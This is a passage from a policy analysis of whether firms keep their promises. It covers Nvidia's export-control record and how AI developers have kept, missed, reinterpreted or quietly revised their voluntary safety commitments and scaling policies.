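The prosecution announced in December 2025 concerned at least $160 million of chips that a Texas company and its partners exported or tried to export over about eight months. The company's owner pleaded guilty and faced up to ten years in prison. If smugglers were trading at the pace the Financial Times found, this case covered only about 6 percent of eight months' trade. Other investigations will have caught more, so the share caught overall is somewhat higher.

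### Nvidia's account of its record

In May 2025, Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of anyone diverting Nvidia's AI chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that he acknowledged for the first time, at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, that smugglers had taken them to China. He maintained that the company had complied with the law. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he testified that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on to China or planning to.

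This claim is about what Nvidia believed, so it could be true even if many of its customers were smuggling chips. Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia chips. Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting them. Yet *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because, when it inspected the company's data centres, it had the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to look inside some of the boxes. A careful company would stop sales on a suspicion, but this also means that Nvidia had a reason for concern well before Huang acknowledged the problem in public.

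Senators from both parties were unconvinced. Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of misleading investors and the public, which he denied. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, asked whether companies like Nvidia could handle such sensitive technology without permanent oversight. No court or agency has found that Nvidia broke the export rules, and a Justice Department official has said it has no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. House Democrats also want to know whether government officials mishandled the investigation of diverted chips, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports.

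Earlier experiments found that people trust someone who does a good deed without first checking what they would have to give up. A seller doesn't earn trust by failing to check on its customers, because it gains from not knowing. Huang told the senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling", and listed new measures including a chief compliance officer, a board committee on export controls and software that helps locate chips. The software could matter most because it would make it much harder for Nvidia to remain unaware of diversion. How much it adds to the company's credibility depends on whether the government can see the results.

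### What is a clean record worth?

Seagate's penalty was more than twice what the bureau thought the company had earned from the sales. If a firm keeps its profit from an illegal sale and pays twice that amount when caught, breaking the rule is profitable on average whenever the chance of detection is below 50 percent. If a caught firm would also lose future business worth three times the profit, because governments and customers no longer trusted it, the threshold drops to 20 percent. The risk to its reputation therefore deters the firm when the chance of detection is between 20 and 50 percent. At a detection rate near 6 percent, even the penalty and the lost business together would not be enough.

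A dominant supplier also risks losing less of that future business. Buyers have few substitutes for Nvidia's chips, and the American government regards the company as essential to its lead in AI. Huang resigned in November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and returned within two weeks. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Trump telephoned him twice during his absence and that Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board. A frontier lab that a government depended on might expect similar protection.

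A low detection rate also makes a clean record less informative. Suppose one exporter in five lets restricted goods through. If inspectors catch 10 percent of these exporters, an exporter with a clean record still has an 18 percent chance of letting restricted goods through. If they catch 80 percent, the chance falls to about 5 percent. A company that wants credit for its clean record therefore has an interest in stricter monitoring, even though the monitoring will be expensive and intrusive for it.

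Heavier penalties make a firm's clean record stronger evidence that it has complied, but weaker evidence that it would comply without them. When inspectors catch most violations and fines far exceed the profits, principled and opportunistic firms behave alike. That is enough for a regulator who only needs to keep the chips out of China, but the record is of little use to someone deciding whether to trust the same firm to keep a promise that no inspector can check.

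## How well have AI companies kept their published safety promises?

Without standard external audits, outsiders have to compare a company's safety promises with what it has chosen to reveal. Researchers and campaign groups have done this for the promises companies made to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024. Journalists and former employees have uncovered most of what is known about individual cases.

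### The White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- test models for dangerous abilities, including by having people attack them (red-teaming)
- share information about risks
- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
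- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-generated sound and images
- publish reports on their models
- study risks to society
- work on problems such as climate change

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team discussed the rest.

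The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). No other company scored above 53 percent, and Apple came last with 13 percent. The table shows how much the results varied between indicators.

| What companies promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
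| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report what their models should not be used for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Test for every kind of risk listed | 2 |
| Empower their trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Of the eight commitments, companies did best on marking AI-generated content, averaging 92 percent. Half of the companies earned these points automatically because they made no audio or image models, but the other half averaged 84 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, with eleven scoring zero. They also scored low on rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws, at 34 percent.

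The low score for protecting weights is probably due partly to secrecy. Weights are among a lab's most valuable assets, so it has a strong commercial reason to guard them, but publishing details of how it does so could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that the companies had promised public disclosure in only one of the eight commitments. A zero therefore means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a commitment, and the company may still have kept it.

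The scores can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues point out that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave credit for any constructive step because the commitment was too vague for a stricter test.

Even an accurate score would not show that the commitments changed anything. Every company reports what its models can do, but it would do so anyway to attract customers. The companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The same selection problem makes it hard to tell whether treaties change what states do.

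### Who published a framework after Seoul?

One of the Seoul commitments is much easier to check. The sixteen original signatories agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Nine published one in time. xAI posted a draft, IBM and Samsung published documents that covered only part of what they had promised, and four companies published nothing.

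Four more companies joined later, and two of them, Magic and Nvidia, also published frameworks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, though the list is undated. The six signatories that had published nothing to meet the commitment were Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.ai), Inflection, 01.AI, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

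Publishing a framework was only part of the promise. Nine days after the deadline, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) graded the original sixteen companies on every component and concluded that ten had fallen short, including Meta, which had published a framework. Six companies received an F, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. The group found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete even at the companies that had done the most, though it credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons.

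### The 2026 AI Safety Index

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. WBUR covered the index in July in *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Seoul promise to publish a framework |
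|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Published |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Published |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Published |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Published |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | Signed but not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | Did not sign |
| xAI | F | D | Published |
| DeepSeek | F | F | Did not sign |
| Mistral | F | F | Signed but not published |

Mistral and Z.ai were by then almost 16 months late. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). This may be fair for some of the indicators, but a company that releases its models openly can still publish a framework, and Mistral had promised to do so.

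xAI's grade shows how little a published framework may be worth. The reviewers found that nothing in it connected a breach of xAI's risk thresholds to a decision about releasing the model. They gave it only a slightly better grade than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had no framework at all. They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause.

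The index measures safety practices in general, so a company could get a poor grade without breaking any promise. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, and Axios noted that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The institute cannot verify most of what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are true. The reviewers also chose how much weight to give each indicator. The overall grades therefore depend on judgement, unlike the last column of the table, which lists documented facts.

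### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and had never come close to giving it the promised 20%.

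OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Leike that the company had "a lot more to do". That August, Altman restated the promise as at least 20 percent of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company". OpenAI also told US senators that it had never meant the pledge for a single team.

The original wording leaves some room for this reading, because OpenAI had said in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute. The promise was also smaller than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. It would have had to provide 20 units over four years, or 5 a year if spread evenly. If it was using 300 units a year by 2025, 5 would be less than 2 percent of the total.

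Altman's version covers a share of all the company's computing power, a much larger base, but "safety efforts" could include routine work such as filtering harmful requests. OpenAI has not published figures to check either version against. The four years had barely begun when the team dissolved, so "reinterpreted" is safer to say than "broken", though according to Fortune, OpenAI was not keeping the promise as the team understood it.

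### Models released before their safety reports

The White House signatories promised to publish reports, including the results of safety tests, for "all new significant model public releases within scope". Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and let all its users try it within days, but published no safety report until 16 April. Google said that the release was "experimental" and that it had already tested the model for safety. The first report was short, and outside experts complained that it left out important details.

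In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. It seems fairest to say that Google kept its reporting promise late, because people need a safety report most when they are deciding whether to use a model, and millions could already use this one. Google could argue that it wasn't late, since the White House text sets no deadline for reports.

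OpenAI has published late too. It released GPT-4o in May 2024 and the report on the model's safety tests almost three months later. When it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it published no such report and explained that the model was "not a frontier model".

OpenAI's explanation depends on what "current" means in the White House commitments. The version OpenAI signed covers models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gives GPT-4 as an example of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, when OpenAI signed, the promise covers GPT-4.1, which is more capable than GPT-4. If it means the date of each release, the promise doesn't cover GPT-4.1, because OpenAI already offered stronger models. On the second reading, a company could release many capable models without reports, as long as each was slightly weaker than the best one available.

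### xAI's missed deadline

The draft framework that xAI posted in February 2025 applied only to unspecified future models. The company promised a revised version "within three months", or by 10 May, but missed that date without publicly explaining why. In July it released Grok 4, which it called the most intelligent model in the world, without a safety report. It published a finished framework and a report on Grok 4 on 20 August, more than three months after its own deadline and six months after the deadline it had accepted in Seoul.

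This is one of the clearest cases because xAI chose the date itself and the task was small. Much smaller companies, such as Cohere and Magic, had already published frameworks.

### Did Anthropic promise not to advance the frontier?

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it announced that the models set "new industry benchmarks". Critics accused the company of breaking a promise not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Some people who had spoken with Anthropic's leaders said those conversations had led them to believe that it would not release a model that significantly advanced the frontier.

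Anthropic did not publicly promise never to release the best model. In a 2023 essay on its views about safety, it said it generally did not publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said that it had trained the first Claude in 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. But it argued that some safety research requires the most advanced models, which gave it a reason to build them.

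Outsiders can't settle what Anthropic's leaders said in private, so the alleged promise is too vague to judge. But the company may still have benefited if people's belief in the promise helped it attract staff or investors who worried about a race. A company that learns that people believe it has made a promise, and doesn't correct them, should expect some of them to feel betrayed.

A company can also keep a narrow promise and still disappoint people who expected more. Anthropic forbids the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In 2026, press reports linked its technology to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei admitted that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. Sabina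 Nong, who led evidence collection for the index, told a journalist that even a mistake by Claude would not have breached those limits (Krishan, 2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*).

### Are promises kept mainly where they cost little?

The table classifies the main promises by outcome and gives a rough estimate of what each would cost to keep.

| Promise | What happened | Outcome | Cost of keeping it |
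|---|---|---|---|
| White House signatories: report what models can do | All 16 did | Kept | Almost none |
| Nine Seoul signatories: publish a framework by February 2025 | Published on time, though some were incomplete | Kept | Low |
| xAI: finish its framework within three months | Published after six | Kept late | Low |
| Google: report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Published 22 days after release | Kept late | Low |
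| OpenAI: report on significant new models | No report for GPT-4.1 | Reinterpreted | Low |
| Mistral and Z.ai: publish a framework | Nothing by June 2026 | Broken | Low |
| OpenAI: 20 percent of computing power | Restated to cover the whole company | Reinterpreted | High |
| Anthropic: not to advance the frontier | No agreed wording | Too vague to judge | High |
| Seoul signatories: neither develop nor deploy a model that is too dangerous | Each company sets its own threshold | Too vague to judge | Potentially very high |

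Every promise that companies have clearly kept was easy to keep, though they failed to keep some other easy ones. The promises that would demand a lot of them mostly have loose or disputed wording, so it is hard to say whether anyone has broken them. The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model is the most important example. The Future of Life Institute found that companies' thresholds are rarely numerical, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence would oblige a company to stop.

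Other promises are hard to judge because the results are secret. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed in 2025 to tell one another about serious threats and vulnerabilities. Their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, announced in February 2026 that members had done so, but did not disclose which companies had shared information or about what kinds of incident.

Companies also reversed some restrictions that had become expensive. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually dropped those bans between 2024 and 2026, as they sought defence work. The companies had reserved the right to change most of these policies, so dropping them openly was not a breach in the same sense as missing a deadline. But the reversals do suggest that a restriction is less secure once a large customer wants it removed.

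This evidence is too limited to establish a firm pattern. The individual cases came to light because critics thought a company had done something wrong, so these cases make broken promises look more common than they are. My estimates of how hard each promise is to keep are also easy to dispute. For example, a safety report takes little work to write, but waiting for one could delay a launch by weeks while a competitor releases its own model.

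The broken promises that would have been easy to keep may be the most revealing. A few people can write a framework like the one Mistral promised in a few weeks. A company that doesn't do even that either is badly organised or expects to lose very little by breaking its word.

### Has anyone paid for breaking a promise?

No AI company has paid a fine for breaking the White House or Seoul commitments, because neither set included penalties. The visible consequences have been criticism, political pressure and departures. OpenAI lost Leike to Anthropic within weeks of the dispute over computing power, and senators questioned the company about its safety practices. Google faced the politicians' letter and a protest outside its London office.

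A financial penalty is much harder to find. Investors valued OpenAI at about $86 billion in early 2024 and $157 billion that October, five months after the Superalignment team collapsed. The US Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, two months after xAI missed its deadline. The broken or disputed promises may still have cost both companies money, but when a company's value rises by more than 80 percent in a year, nobody could detect a 5 percent loss from damaged trust.

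Public grades are a mild penalty at best. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the latest index and stopped answering the institute's survey. Anthropic stayed in first place even though one reviewer thought its retreat from its pause promise had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". A ranking puts little pressure on the leading company to keep its promises if its competitors are doing worse. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute and so has an interest in the survey being seen as influential, told Axios that it was already influencing discussions inside companies.

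Google did publish a safety report for its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, on the day of its release in November 2025. Public criticism may have helped, but European rules requiring documentation had also taken effect that August. Since January 2026, California law has allowed civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to follow its own published framework. The penalties make published promises more costly to break, but also give companies a reason to promise less.

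## Can a lab revise a promise without losing its credibility?

AI companies make safety promises about models that nobody has built yet, so they are likely to get some of them wrong. A lab that can never change a promise may have to choose between acting foolishly and breaking its word. But if it can change any promise whenever it likes, others have little reason to rely on it. Central banks and trade negotiators faced this problem long before AI companies.

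### How an exception can strengthen a promise

An escape clause is a stated condition under which a promise no longer binds. In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), the economist Susanne Lohmann examined a government that appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but keeps the power to overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. In her model, the government does best when the penalty is above zero but finite. In ordinary times, overruling the banker isn't worth the penalty, so inflation stays low. In a severe crisis, it would be worth it, so the banker, foreseeing this, moves policy just far enough toward what the government wants to keep it from stepping in.

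Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner applied similar reasoning to trade in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). Governments sign trade agreements without knowing which of their industries will later demand protection. If an agreement lets a government raise a tariff temporarily in exchange for accepting a penalty, the government can get through a bad year without abandoning the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner concluded that such clauses make agreements easier to reach and more durable, provided the penalty is large enough to discourage overuse.

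Suppose a lab would gain 2 by setting its safeguards aside in an ordinary year and 11 in an emergency, which happens one year in ten. Keeping other people's trust is worth 8 to it. If its promise has no exceptions, the lab keeps it in ordinary years and breaks it in the first emergency, after which nobody trusts it. Now add an exception that preserves trust but reduces the lab's gain by 5 when used. In an ordinary year, using it would leave the lab 3 worse off. In an emergency, the lab gains 11, loses 5 and keeps trust worth 8, for a total of 14, more than the 11 it would get by breaking its promise. The lab therefore keeps its promise, and the safeguards stay in place nine years out of ten.

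Any penalty between 2 and 8 has this effect. Below 2, the lab uses the exception every year, and above 8, it prefers to break the promise outright. The penalty also discourages false claims, because a lab that would lose 5 won't invent an emergency to gain 2. If the only penalty is embarrassment, others need to be able to check whether the emergency is real, since a plausible excuse removes most of the embarrassment.

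A lab that can rewrite its promise for any reason can exempt itself from the promise in any situation. The only penalty is the reputation it loses by doing so, and nobody knows in advance how large that loss will be. If the loss is close to zero, the promise only describes the lab's current plans.

### The pause promise in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic promised to stop building more capable models, or to hold back their release, if it became able to build them before it could follow the matching safety procedures (quoted in Zhu, 2026, *Silent Revision*).

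The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. The policy's example was a reckless bad actor who was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Version 2 widened this exception considerably. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

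This clause was reasonable in some respects by the standards of the trade models. Anthropic had stated it in advance, and using it would have embarrassed a company that sells its models as safe. But outsiders would have had trouble checking whether a rival was "about to" pass a threshold.

The same revision also softened the promise to pause. If Anthropic could not immediately implement the required safeguards, it would now "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could approve simpler temporary measures. Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account of the revision. More specific promises to pause training remained, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic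 models without adequate safeguards.

The table lists the main changes, most of them from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Effective | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promised to pause if safeguards fell behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Widened the escape clause, allowed interim safeguards and lengthened the interval between full evaluations |
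| 2.1 | March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Stopped requiring level 3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the pause promise and added risk reports and a safety roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarified the threshold for automated AI research and stated that Anthropic remained free to pause |
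| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revised the automated-research threshold again and let fewer employees see complete risk reports |

Some of the smaller changes followed lapses. On its public page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admitted in October 2024 that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months. The company sensibly explained that rushed tests are worse tests, and outsiders might never have known about the delay without its disclosure. But missing a deadline and then doubling it also gives observers reason to wonder whether the lab will keep to the next one.

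### What did version 3.0 replace it with?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, the policy recommends that once AI can dramatically speed up AI research, every leading developer should have security good enough to stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing a model. Anthropic itself promises less than this, saying it will maintain its existing level 3 protections, fund ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of its critical development work, and test its models for dangerous tendencies.

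The new version requires a risk report every three to six months, which must cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. If the company goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because rivals are doing the same, it must explain this reasoning. Both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must then approve the report. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". It has met some of these goals. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards in October 2026, almost three months early. But Anthropic both chose that goal and judged whether it had met it.

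Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is the only lab that has or is approaching a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay as needed to match them. It makes no promise to delay in the more likely situation, where several labs are close together and some are careless.

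Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's new policy reverses the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not match them. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do, or if it is well ahead. Its promise to delay while in the lead is fairly weak evidence of principle, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model of racing firms, a leader that only maximises profit sometimes pauses too.

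### Why did Anthropic drop the pause?

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change when it announced version 3.0 of its policy. The main one was a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while less careful ones continue, the least careful set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. The company had hoped that reaching a danger threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but its test results were too ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but even a lengthy laboratory trial didn't settle whether the risk was high. Governments had also been slow to act. The strictest protection against theft that the old policy might eventually have required was "currently not possible", according to the research organisation RAND.

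Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to secure the models against state-backed thieves in that time without something like a pause, possibly one lasting years. He also thought a pause by Anthropic alone would make it look alarmist and encourage its rivals.

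He also argued that if a company must stop once it declares that a model has crossed a threshold, it has a strong incentive to find that the model hasn't. This is a serious objection to tying severe consequences to a company's judgement about itself. An outside evaluator could make that judgement instead, but in early 2026 few organisations had the expertise and access to do so.

Later events give this argument some support. In a prospectus amendment filed on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that a safety document dated the day before had said Anthropic's newest released model probably did not meet the threshold by itself. Zinner adds that both statements could be true. A company facing a compulsory pause might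 well have waited for stronger evidence. But Anthropic's candour has other explanations, since a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors in a prospectus. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had also called it plausible that models Anthropic had in July were already past the company's early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk.

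Anthropic rewrote the policy instead of using its escape clause, and neither argument explains why. The company acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers continued, had "not yet arisen". It therefore relied on its general power to amend the policy, which had fewer conditions. Karnofsky did not think it would obviously have been wrong to wait until the clause was needed, but he believed the old requirements were already distorting the company's safety work. Williams and Freund add that invoking the clause would have given Anthropic a reason to understate how much risk its own models added.

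### Had people been told that the promise was binding?

Anthropic always reserved the right to change its policy, so on a strict reading it broke no promise. Critics reply that its staff had given a different impression. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) collected their evidence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to back out. In one public exchange, someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that Anthropic would never change them.

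The strongest support for the critics comes from inside the company. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who thinks version 3.0 is an improvement, conceded that the first version and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound much more "ironclad" than they were. He called this poor judgement, including his own. Karnofsky also wished the original policy had not given so strong an impression of a unilateral commitment, though he said he had never expected it to lead to a voluntary pause. His 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment had recommended escape clauses for this kind of competitive pressure.

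This matters because people acted on the impression. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and promote voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict rules. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some part in recruitment but questioned whether it had weakened regulation. In Kydland and Prescott's terms, these are the early decisions that a promise influences and nobody can reverse later. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2023 because of the pause promise can resign, but can't recover the years they spent helping it become a leader in AI.

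Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on, and that this would make future agreements harder. He did not think the company should pause merely because it had said it would, and he credited it with announcing the change before it needed to use it. He wanted it to say it was "intending" to carry out its remaining plans. Habryka agreed that the old policy was unworkable, and thought Anthropic should abandon it and answer for having made it.

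Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but reached a more favourable verdict. They worried that Anthropic would now be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reports. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an open admission to a promise it would not keep. They also noted that the company could have made less demanding unconditional promises, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals.

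The damage therefore depends on whether people had believed Anthropic's promise to pause. Anyone who took it literally has good reason to give less weight to the next promise. Skeptics learned little from its removal, and may even trust Anthropic's remaining promises more because they are easier to keep.

Anthropic has since held back models without having promised to. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from the same month, Amodei (2026) still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that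 he was wrong if the company ever paused for a long time at significant cost, and it is too early to say whether this pause qualifies. Even a long pause would differ from Anthropic's old promise, because rivals and regulators could not have counted on it in advance.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added an escape clause to its framework that allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capabilities, OpenAI's two categories of serious danger, without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

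OpenAI's clause is better in one respect than Anthropic's in version 2, because outsiders can see when a rival releases a model but can only guess when one is about to pass a threshold. OpenAI also listed the clause in its summary of changes, so readers did not have to find it. But OpenAI decides whether the rival's safeguards are comparable, and a public acknowledgement may do it little harm if its customers want the less restricted model.

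The clause also depends on the least careful company in the industry. Suppose five rivals each have a 10 percent chance of releasing a dangerous model without comparable safeguards in a given year. The chance that at least one does, making the exception available, is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. If the other labs have similar clauses, one careless release could loosen safeguards at all of them. Google DeepMind has also moved in this direction. According to Zhu, its September 2025 framework, unlike the previous version, lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to release it.

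A lab could limit this chain reaction by making the exception temporary. If OpenAI had to restore its safeguards after six months unless an outside body agreed that the danger remained, a rival's lapse would do less lasting damage.

### How often do labs change promises without saying so?

Public debate about version 3.0 focused on the pause, which Anthropic had openly discussed. Zhu asked how many other changes readers would miss if they relied on a developer's own account. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks. Seven of the developers had published at least two labelled versions, and Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, tracking 710 commitments from one version to the next.

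Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly the developer was obliged, what it would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Zhu then checked each material change against the developer's own account of the revision, whether a changelog, marked-up copy or announcement. Under the strict standard, a change was silent unless a reader of that account would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. Under the lenient standard, a change was silent only if the account mentioned neither the commitment nor the specific group it belonged to.

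Developers published an account of their changes for eight of the twelve revisions, and the other four were all xAI's. The eight contained 392 material changes, of which 64 percent were silent under the strict standard and 30 percent under the lenient one. Only the strict standard counts a change as silent when the developer mentioned it in general terms.

| Revision | Material changes | Silent, strict standard | Silent, lenient standard | Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them |
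|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
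| xAI, four revisions | 88 | No account | No account | 65% |

Across all twelve pairs, 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Developers were also less open about these changes. Under the strict standard, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings.

Some of the unannounced changes matter. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models, but the second version of its framework kept only a discretionary clause about outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned this. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020 to 2024. It removed the number and the dates while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's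 policy dropped a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of many of its smaller revisions but did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision.

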